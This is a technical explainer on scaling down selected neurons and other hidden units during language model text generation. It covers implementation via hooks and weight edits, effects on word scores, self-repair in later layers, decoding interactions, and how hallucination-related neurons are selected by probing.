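# Scaling Down Selected Hidden Units During Text Generation in Language Models

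## What is scaled, and where in the model

Scaling down hidden units is a technique for changing a language model's text without retraining the model. A hidden unit is any quantity inside the model that can be multiplied by a number, most often a single neuron. While the model generates text, a few lines of added code multiply the activations (the momentary values) of chosen units by a factor of at least 0 but less than 1, and the model continues computing with the scaled values. The weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change. Researchers use the technique mainly to find out what particular units do. Some also hope to use it to reduce unwanted behaviour, especially made-up facts.

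In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, list academic references from memory, and checked each one against a bibliographic database and the web. Only 17.5% of the references had the right authors. From the model's 1,769,472 neurons, Chen and colleagues had picked 78 whose activity tended to be higher when the author names were wrong. When they multiplied the activations of these 78 by 0.5 while the model wrote the references again, 24.2% had the right authors, but the share with correct titles fell from 76.3% to 68.4%. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so the model gained six or seven correct author lists and lost about eight correct titles, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

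Scaling can also be used to change a single answer. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) start with a model that continues the prompt "Rome is in" with "France". They try to change the prediction to "Italy" only by multiplying a few activation vectors by scalars.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one (greedy decoding picks the most probable) and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of runs, and an edit inside the model applies in each of them.

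During a run, the model keeps one vector for each token, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 64 in the Qwen model above. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes an output of the same length and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream.

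After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A unit in the middle of the model can therefore affect the next token by contributing directly to the final vector or by changing what later layers compute.

### The neuron as a coefficient

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, a study of neurons whose activity predicts made-up answers, write the feed-forward block of the models they examine in two steps:

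z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

h = W_down z

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the block. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn x into a much wider vector, σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The result z has 27,648 entries per layer in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 10,240 in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Each entry z_j is the activation of one neuron. The down-projection W_down turns z into h, which has the same width as the residual stream, and the model adds h to the stream.

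One can write the second step as a sum over neurons:

h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m

where w_j is column j of W_down. This way of reading the block comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Training settles the vector w_j, and it is the same for every input. The coefficient z_j is the only thing about the neuron's output that varies from token to token. So a neuron always writes along one line in the residual stream, and its activation says how far along the line and in which of the two directions. The models of Geva and colleagues had an older block without the gate, but the sum is the same, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, use it for 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

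To see whether these fixed vectors mean anything, Geva and colleagues compared them with the vocabulary vectors. This comparison ranks the words each neuron pushes up. One neuron in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list. Graduate students then looked for common themes in the top 30 words of each neuron in a random sample. In GPT-2, about 37% of these words belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors, but most of the words had no theme that a human reader could spot.

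Geva and colleagues also used this reading to reduce toxic output. From the word lists, they picked by hand ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and set their coefficients to 3, a high value for this model. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When an automatic toxicity grader chose the ten neurons, toxicity fell only to 52.7%, so the effect depended a good deal on which neurons were chosen. The experiment changes the same coefficients that scaling multiplies, but it is not strictly scaling, because it replaces them with a constant regardless of what the model computed. It also turns up wanted neurons instead of turning down unwanted ones.

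### The edit and the hook

For each neuron j in the selected set, the edit is

z_j ← α·z_j

where α is the scaling factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the neuron, and values above 1 amplify it. Gao and colleagues work out what this does to the block. If one neuron is scaled, the output becomes

h(α) = h + (α − 1) z_j w_j

so a factor of 0.5 takes away half of what that neuron was contributing to this token. Two things follow from the formula. Where the neuron is silent (z_j = 0) the edit does nothing, and where it is strongly active the edit is large. And since z_j in a gated block can be negative, scaling down means moving the activation towards zero from either side. A neuron that was pushing some words down will push them down less.

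Unlike scaling, an additive edit changes a neuron's activation even when the neuron is inactive. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes an edit that adds a fixed amount to one neuron's activation at the same place, the input of the down-projection.

In software the usual tool is a hook, a function that the library running the model calls each time the computation reaches a certain point. Chen and colleagues put theirs on the down-projection, where it receives z just before the multiplication by W_down. In Python-like pseudocode:

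```
def scale(neurons, alpha):
    def hook(module, inputs):
        z = inputs[0].clone()        # one row of activations per token
        z[..., neurons] *= alpha
        return (z,)
    return hook

handles = []
for layer, neurons in selected.items():
    down = model.layers[layer].mlp.down_proj
    handles.append(down.register_forward_pre_hook(scale(neurons, 0.5)))

text = model.generate(prompt)        # the hook runs at every step

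for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()                  # the original model is back
```

The first run inside `generate` processes the whole prompt at once, so z has a row for every prompt token. After that, the model usually processes one new token per run. The hook fires on every run, so the edit affects both prompt and answer tokens. Anyone who wants to leave the prompt unedited has to add a condition.

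If the selected neurons sit in several layers, edits in the earlier layers change the input to the later ones, where α then multiplies an activation that may differ from the one in an unedited run. Most software also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time. If a hook is removed halfway through an answer, those stored results still carry its effect, so restoring the unedited model's behavior requires a fresh run.

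*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies the factor slightly earlier, to the gate values after σ and before the product with the other branch. This has the same effect as scaling z_j, because z_j is the product of the two branches. Applying α inside σ would generally give a different result, because σ is nonlinear and halving its input does not generally halve its output. Adding a constant to the gate value also differs from adding it to z_j, because the other branch then multiplies the constant.

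### The same edit in the weights

Scaling a neuron's activation at every token has an exact counterpart in the weights. The neuron's contribution to the block is z_j w_j, and

(α·z_j) w_j = z_j (α·w_j)

The left side describes the hook, which multiplies the activation of unit j by α. The right side leaves the activation unchanged and multiplies column j of W_down by α instead. Both give the same h for every input, up to rounding. Whatever the model does with h afterwards, greedy decoding therefore produces the same text, unless rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

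*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as multiplying the activations that enter the down-projection in its method section, and as scaling the down-projection's weights in its results section. The two operations are mathematically equivalent.

Deleting a column is the special case α = 0. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used it to erase whole kinds of fact from BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. For each relation, such as a person's place of birth, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their output vectors to zero. Erasing place of birth raised perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996 on prompts about that relation, but only from 120.3 to 121.6 on other relations. Erasing work locations affected other relations more, raising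 their perplexity by about 10%.

Using a hook is equivalent to editing the weights only when α is the same for every token and request. In that case, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. An edited weight file runs in ordinary software, with no extra code and no extra computation per token. A hook is easier to undo, and unlike a fixed column, it can scale the units only in the answer, only for certain requests, or by a factor that changes from token to token.

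### Other units

Nothing in the procedure requires the unit to be a neuron, but the meaning of the edit changes with the unit.

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from the tokens it can attend to into a short vector, and an output matrix writes that vector into the residual stream. Multiplying the vector by α shrinks everything the head writes at that token. Multiplying the head's block of columns in the output matrix by α does the same at every token. Unlike a neuron, which has only one direction to write in, a head can write in many directions depending on what it has gathered, so a single factor reduces its useful and unwanted contributions together.

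One can also scale everything that a layer adds to the residual stream. If the layer's output is o, the stream becomes x + α·o, and a factor of 0 skips the layer. The factor has to multiply o and not the stream, because the stream also holds the contributions of all earlier layers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports multiplying whole component outputs by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 at every forward pass, in models that take images as well as text. Stoehr and colleagues also scale whole activation vectors, and their scalars can strengthen, weaken or reverse a direction that the model already encodes. Reversal requires a negative factor, so it does not count as suppression.

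Unlike the other units, sparse autoencoder features are not ready-made parts of the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. To scale a feature, one runs the autoencoder at each step, reads the feature's activation f along its direction d, and subtracts (1 − α)·f·d from the model's vector. A feature may match a human concept better than a neuron does, but scaling it takes extra computation, and the edit is only as good as the decomposition. If d is an arbitrary direction in the residual stream, scaling a single column of the model's weights generally cannot produce the same effect.

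### How the method developed

Early work looked for neurons tied to particular facts. Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and traced the correct answer to an average of about four neurons per fact. Setting a fact's neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. When they chose neurons just for being highly active, setting them to 0 lowered the probability by only 1.47%. These are relative changes in the probability of one missing word, so they are weak evidence about running text. It is also doubtful that such neurons are specific to facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports similar suppression for grammar. In GPT-2, turning off "singular" neurons made singular verbs much less probable and barely affected plural verbs. The effect was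 weaker in the larger LLaMA-2, which the paper attributes to each neuron mattering less in a bigger model.

The toxicity experiment of Geva and colleagues extended the method from filling one blank to steering whole continuations. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) refers to zeroing or amplifying selected neurons as standard, with Dai and colleagues as the precedent. Most of the recent interest comes from the work of Gao and colleagues, who scaled H-neurons, fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, by factors from 0 to 3. The citation experiment of Chen and colleagues builds directly on that work. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), however, setting such neurons to zero in three models changed the rate of made-up answers by only 0.0019, which was not statistically significant.

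## How scaling one unit changes the next word and the text after it

Scaling neuron j by α changes the output of its feed-forward block by (α − 1)·z_j·w_j, where z_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is its fixed output vector. The edit does not affect the other neurons in the block, because each computes its activation from the block's input, which stays the same. The changes from several neurons in one block therefore add up exactly. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), which traces behaviours to small groups of feed-forward neurons, notes that changes in different layers do not add up exactly, because an edit in an early layer alters the activations of neurons in later layers. The paper argues that these cross-layer effects are negligible as long as each neuron's own effect is small.

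### From the activation to the word scores

Take a neuron in the last layer, and ignore for now the normalisation step that follows it. A word's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final vector with the word's stored vector u. The edit then changes the word's score by

(α − 1)·z_j·(w_j · u)

The dot product w_j · u is fixed after training. Suppose it is 0.5 for word A and −0.1 for word B. With an activation of 4, the neuron adds 2.0 to A's score and subtracts 0.4 from B's. Suppose the total scores are 6 for A and 5 for B, and all other words score much lower. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and with two words these depend only on the difference between the scores, so A's probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%.

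| α | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 31% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 20% |

At α = 0.25, A's score has dropped by 1.5 points and B's has risen by 0.3, because the neuron was lowering B's score. A's score minus B's is 2.4α − 1.4, so B overtakes A when α falls below about 0.58.

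At another token, the same neuron's activation may be only 0.1. Scaling it by the same factor of 0.25 then lowers A's score by less than 0.04. If the starting scores are the same, A's probability changes by less than one percentage point.

The effect of scaling also depends on the sign of the activation. If the activation in the example is −4, the neuron takes 2.0 away from A and gives 0.4 to B. Scaling it to a quarter then raises A by 1.5 and lowers B by 0.3. Predicting what suppression will do therefore requires knowing the sign of the neuron's activation at that token as well as the words it promotes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes depletion neurons, which remove from the residual stream the direction that opens their gate, so scaling one down leaves more of that direction in place.

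Shrinking negative activations can do damage of its own. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), clamping only the negative inputs to the nonlinear function in a small, selected group of neurons worsened grammar and perplexity far more than the paper's control edits did. This is evidence that negative activations are more than a by-product of smooth nonlinear functions, which let small negative values through where older functions returned zero.

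### The final normalisation

Before a model compares its final vector with the vocabulary, it divides the vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. An edit that shortens the final vector lowers S to some S′, and every score then goes up by the same factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the combined effect for an attention head in the last layer. One can write it for any edit at that point as

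new score = (S/S′) × (old score + direct change)

where the direct change is the one computed with the old S. If S/S′ is 1.02 in the worked example, A ends at 4.59 instead of 4.5 and B at 5.41 instead of 5.3. A has regained a little of its score, yet its probability is slightly lower than before the rescaling. A common factor stretches the gap between two words and cannot reverse their order.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers and models. The estimate is for the score of the correct next word. High-scoring competitors gain from the rescaling too, so the model's preference for the correct word recovers by less than the 30% suggests. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector because a model's components tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda tested one head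 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where it contributed most. S fell on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Suppression also moves a unit towards zero, but a single neuron typically writes much less than a head, so S will hardly change for most neurons.

Entropy neurons are the exception. They sit in the last layer and have unusually long output vectors, yet they hardly change the scores of words relative to each other. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains why. GPT-2 Small turns a final vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. Roughly a dozen independent directions in this 768-dimensional space have almost no direct effect on the scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the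 final vector longer and so raises S, which shrinks all scores and flattens the probabilities.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They did this once with S free to vary and once with S held at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, holding S fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some of them most of it. They found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined GPT-2 models without normalisation layers. The same neurons still have long output vectors in these models, but they cannot act through S.

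Scaling down an entropy neuron should make the model more confident. If S falls by a fifth, scores of 6 and 5 become 7.5 and 6.25, and A goes from 73% to 78%. *INTRYGUE* (2026) compares the way entropy neurons flatten the probabilities to raising the softmax temperature, which makes sampled text more varied, so suppressing these neurons resembles lowering the temperature. The top word rarely changes, but the added confidence can still be harmful. Stolfo and colleagues found that when a passage repeats earlier text, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the error when the text departs from the pattern.

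The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every word's score in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. Scaling one of these shifts probability between common and rare words across the whole vocabulary. Someone who selects neurons for a particular behaviour could include either kind by accident, and scaling it would then change the text in ways that have little to do with that behaviour.

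### How later layers respond

Most units that researchers scale are not in the last layer, so later layers compute from a changed vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish two effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in a word's score when all other components keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when the other components' outputs can change too. In a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect the reverse, since damage to one layer should disturb the layers that depend on it.

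One study used 1,209 prompts that called for facts, such as which sport a named player plays. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's highest-scoring word. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Researchers call this self-repair. Its discoverers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

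Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and looked for self-repair on ordinary text. They found it in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct word's score rose after the removal.

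Some of the repair comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose an early unit adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. Partial scaling works the same way if the later neuron responds in proportion. In the worked example, a factor of 0.25 directly lowers A's score by 1.5, but with such a neuron downstream the score would fall by only 0.45, to 5.55. If B still rises to 5.3, A stays ahead with a probability of 56%, and greedy decoding still picks it.

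Rushing and Nanda showed that a few neurons can do a large part of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the final layer restored at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

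*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested whether later neurons respond in proportion to changes in earlier ones. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements as true or false, and every true statement had a false twin that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the score difference between the two verdicts. The researchers moved the activation of these neurons in steps, from its value on one statement to its value on the twin, and measured how the contribution of later units changed. Of the 81 later units that the change could reach, 68 responded reliably along a straight line. Lines fitted at the two ends and the midpoint predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Beyond the twin's value, the response levelled off.

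Of these 68 units, 52 opposed the key neurons, most of them before any edit. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair does not require a backup that switches on when something breaks. A unit that constantly opposes a signal has less to oppose when the signal weakens. The proportion of opposing units is specific to their sample, because they chose units that write words about truth and falsity. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the general idea, reporting that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token of an ordinary run.

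How far multiplying by α moves a neuron along this scale depends on its starting activation. Say a key neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 1 on its false twin. On the true statement, a factor of 0.25 erases the neuron's signal by lowering its activation to 1, the twin's value. A factor of 0 lowers it further, into the range where the response may level off. On the false statement, a factor of 0.25 strengthens the signal by lowering the activation from 1 to 0.25, further from the value for "true".

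How much of the loss reaches the output may depend on the model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to retrieve "Mary". They removed the attention heads that copy the right name and compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss, a 0.5-point drop in the score gap between the two names. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up the whole loss and a little more. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 points of the loss remained. Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the answer's score. These subtract about 1.1 points in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model can recover less when they subtract less.

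Partially weakening heads also produced repair. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately poor method to store the weights of ten such heads in the smallest model very coarsely. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the output fell by only 0.54.

These results come from one narrow task and compare equal losses, not equal scaling factors. At the same factor, a large model may lose less because each unit contributes a smaller share of the computation. Gao and colleagues found that scaling H-neurons changed the behaviour of their larger models less on average. This does not contradict Gupta's result.

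A small change after suppression may therefore mean that the unit does little or that later components compensated. Scaling units one by one will not always distinguish these cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each from the intact model, and the eight known backup heads ranked near the bottom, with an AUROC of 0.60. When it ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed, the backup heads rose to near the top, with an AUROC of 0.94.

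Later layers also dampen disturbances unrelated to a missing component. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a foreign vector to the residual stream and followed its effect through the network. The disturbance along that direction shrank exponentially from layer to layer, and the stream as a whole turned back towards its original direction. An added vector can lie far outside the model's usual range, so the result applies only loosely to scaling.

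### From one word to the whole answer

When a model generates an answer, its first run covers the whole prompt and is called prefill. In every attention block, the software stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, and later tokens draw information from them. Each new token adds its own pair, as *Moment-KV* (2026) describes, so after a prompt of M tokens and an answer of T tokens, the store holds M + T pairs per layer.

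An edit to a feed-forward block in layer 20 changes a token's vector from that point on. It therefore changes the keys and values stored for that token in layers 21 and above, which later tokens attend to. An edit to the feed-forward block in the last layer changes no stored keys or values, so it can affect the later text only by changing which word comes next.

Because of the store, it matters which tokens the edit covers. Scaling the prompt tokens changes how the model processes the question, and that change lasts for the whole answer. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), which studies a different kind of edit, applies it only to the tokens of the user's instruction. Scaling only the new tokens leaves the processing of the question intact, but it misses the first word of the answer, because the model predicts that word from the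 vector of the last prompt token, which it computes during prefill. If the answer is a single token, the edit does nothing. To affect the first word, the hook has to include the last prompt position.

Edits at every step can also build on one another. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that repeated additions of steering vectors amplify each other across layers and time steps, making the result sensitive to the chosen strength. Its method instead changes the stored keys and values once, after prefill. The scaling factor does not compound, because the model computes each token's activation afresh and the hook multiplies it once. The activation at the hundredth token is therefore scaled by α, not by α to the hundredth power. However, changes to the context do accumulate. Each new token reads cache entries that earlier edits have altered, and this may raise or lower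 the neuron's activation before the hook multiplies it.

The larger effect usually comes from the words that the edit changes. Once the model chooses a different word, all the text after it continues from that word, including at tokens where the scaled neuron is inactive. Even a weak edit that changes the chosen word at only 1% of positions would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of changing at least one word in 200 tokens.

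Most changes to the next word are probably harmless. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) expects the likely alternatives at most positions to differ only in wording, but proposes that at a few positions, called forking tokens, a different word changes the outcome. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school mathematics problems, produced by scaling down one direction inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours frequent words, using a factor of 0.65 and greedy decoding. In each example, the edited and unedited solutions began with the same words and first differed at a single token. In one problem, the unedited model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The edited model wrote "invited" instead, included the host and reached the right answer. In all three cases, the unedited model had already ranked the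 better word second or third, so a modest shift in scores was enough to change the choice. The examples were hand-picked, and the paper did not test whether the one token caused the whole difference.

The decoding rule determines how a shift in scores affects the text. With greedy decoding, the chosen word in the worked example changes only when α drops below 0.58. Rounding aside, the edited and unedited texts are identical up to the first changed word, which makes them easy to compare but hides shifts too small to change a word. With plain sampling, the probability of choosing A falls gradually, from 73% without the edit to 60% at α = 0.75 and 45% at α = 0.5. However, two samples may differ even without an edit, so many samples are needed to see the edit's effect.

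Gao and colleagues used both rules. They decoded greedily on questions with false premises and on misleading contexts. For harmful requests, they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 20 most likely words, which they cut to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. Such settings can exaggerate an edit's effect. A temperature of 0.7 divides all scores by 0.7, which raises A from 73% to 81%. Since A alone now reaches 0.8, the rule discards B and the model always writes A. At α = 0.25, A has 24% and B has 76%, so the rule keeps both. With these settings, the edit therefore lowers A's probability from 100% to 24%, rather than from 73% to 31%. The same edit can seem stronger on one benchmark than on another just because the decoding differs.

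### Does a neuron's contribution grow in proportion to α?

Gao and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution with CETT, the length of the neuron's output vector divided by the length of the whole block's output:

CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

They argue that scaling the activation by α scales this measure by α as well. The numerator does so exactly, since the neuron now writes α·z_j·w_j. The denominator changes too, because the neuron is part of the block:

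CETT_j(α) = α‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h + (α − 1) z_j w_j‖

A block has thousands of neurons, so Gao and colleagues assume that one neuron's output is tiny compared with the total. The extra term in the denominator is then negligible, so CETT_j(α) ≈ α·CETT_j.

How good this approximation is depends on two numbers, the original CETT, written c here, and the cosine r of the angle between the neuron's output and the block's. Expanding the denominator gives the exact value:

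CETT_j(α) = α·c / √(1 + 2(α − 1)·c·r + (α − 1)²·c²)

For a neuron with c = 0.01, the proportional rule is off by at most about 2%, even at a factor of 3. For a neuron with c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the rule gives 0.9 at a factor of 3, but the exact value is 0.64. The rule is more accurate for suppression. At α = 0.5, it gives 0.15 for the same neuron, and the exact value is 0.16. As the factor grows, the neuron dominates the block's output and its CETT approaches 1, so proportionality eventually fails for every active neuron.

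CETT also stops scaling in proportion to a neuron's activation when the edit covers many neurons in one layer, even if each contributes little. Suppose the selected neurons together supply 40% of the block's output, in the same direction as the whole. Halving them shrinks the output to 80%, so each one's CETT falls to 0.625 of its old value instead of 0.5, while the CETT of each untouched neuron rises to 1.25 times its old value. If the edit halves every neuron in the layer, no CETT changes, although the block's output is halved. This is unlikely to distort the results on H-neurons much, because they make up about one in 10,000 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, or roughly one per layer. The derivation also treats each activation as fixed, although edits in earlier layers can change it.

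The derivation does not support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that α is linearly related to a neuron's functional importance. CETT compares a neuron with its own block. It does not account for how much the block affects the residual stream, which words the neuron's output vector favours, or how later layers respond. For example, an entropy neuron can have a high CETT but almost never change the top word.

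CETT also ignores direction. Wang and colleagues use a signed measure equal to c·r, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. It is positive when a neuron adds to the block's output and negative when it cancels part of that output, and the values for all neurons in the block add up to 1. Two neurons with c = 0.3 and cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same CETT, but their signed scores are 0.15 and −0.15. Halving the activation of the first shortens the block's output by about 7%, while halving the second lengthens it by about 8%.

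## How the units are selected

A model has too many neurons to scale each one and read the results, so researchers score neurons on example texts and select those with the best scores. Some scores measure how well a neuron's activity predicts a behaviour, while others estimate how much the output would change without the neuron. A neuron can predict a behaviour without contributing to it, so a high predictive score is a weaker reason to scale the neuron down.

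### Sparse probing

Gao and colleagues found H-neurons by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a behaviour from internal activations. The model answered each question from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, ten times with random sampling. They kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and did not count refusals such as "I don't know" as wrong answers. This left 1,000 questions of each kind. The filter removes answers that were wrong only by chance. It also removes every question to which the model gave both right and wrong answers, and a small edit could probably change the answers to those questions most easily.

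GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". For each neuron, Gao and colleagues averaged CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens, so each response gave two lists of averages with one entry per neuron. They labeled the answer-token list 1 if the response was wrong and 0 if it was correct. They always labeled the other list 0. With these labels, a neuron that is active during every factual claim, or throughout a wrong response, is of little use to the probe.

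In the December 2025 version of the paper, the formula for the labels gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the reverse of what the text says. The text must be right, because Gao and colleagues later treat positive weights as signs of a made-up answer. Code written from the formula would select neurons that predict correct answers, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the latest version of the paper.

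The probe is a logistic regression on the averaged CETT values c_j:

Pr(made up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_1 c_1 + θ_2 c_2 + …))

Training chooses the weights θ_j that minimise

prediction error + λ(|θ_1| + |θ_2| + …)

The second term, called an L1 penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues kept the neurons with positive weights.

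The researchers tried several values of λ and kept the one with the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons whose suppression does little harm on TriviaQA, so a good TriviaQA score after suppression is not independent evidence that the edit is safe. Testing for side effects requires other data.

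CETT ignores direction, so a positive weight also doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers the score of the made-up answer. Both kinds of neuron can be strongly active on wrong answers and get positive weights. Scaling down a neuron that lowers the score would make the made-up answer more likely. Before editing, one can check a neuron's direction by computing its direct contribution to the score of the made-up answer, z_j·(w_j · u), on a few examples.

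The labels are also ambiguous, because questions that a model always gets right probably differ from those it always gets wrong in how familiar their subjects are. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, point out that made-up answers can also come from statistical shortcuts and spurious associations. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether its answer is true. If so, a probe may pick neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects. Scaling these down would not supply the missing fact, and it might weaken a signal that helps the model express doubt.

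### Elastic net and stability selection

For their study of citations, Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each field of a reference, using CETT averaged over that field's tokens. They replaced the L1 penalty with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights:

λ(0.8·Σ|θ_j| + 0.1·Σθ_j²)

The squared term encourages neurons with similar activity to share the weight. The researchers then repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the training data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits (at least 13 of 20). From these, they selected the neurons with positive weights, which left the 78 author neurons used in the scaling experiment, along with 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications.

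Repeating the fit in this way is called stability selection, and statisticians have derived a limit on how many irrelevant variables it lets through. If an average fit selects q of p candidates and the threshold is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)·p)

With π = 0.6 and all 1,769,472 neurons of the model as candidates, the limit stays below one as long as each fit selects fewer than about 595 neurons on average. Chen and colleagues report that the limit was well below one. The derivation assumes that all irrelevant candidates are equally likely to be picked, which may not be true of correlated neurons. As a check that does not depend on this assumption, the researchers also shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure, and no neuron passed the threshold.

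Both checks guard against chance relationships, but a neuron can be reliably related to the label without causing the error. If long author lists are wrong more often than short ones, a neuron that responds to long lists will pass both checks. Scaling it down may change the length of the list without making the names more reliable.

The threshold can also exclude useful neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the same information and each fit selects only one of them, at random. Each neuron then appears in about half of the fits, and the 60% rule drops both. The squared term makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The neurons that pass stability selection are fairly safe choices, but they may not include every neuron that matters.

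The depth of the selected neurons varies by field. About 60% of the author neurons are in the middle third of the 64 layers, while two thirds of the DOI neurons are in the first third. Year and title neurons tend to be in the last third. An edit to the DOI neurons therefore passes through many more layers that can dampen or spread it.

### Attribution scores

Probes use only activations and labels. Attribution methods also use the model's output, and estimate how much each neuron supports it. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* uses the score

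A_j = z_j · ∂P/∂z_j

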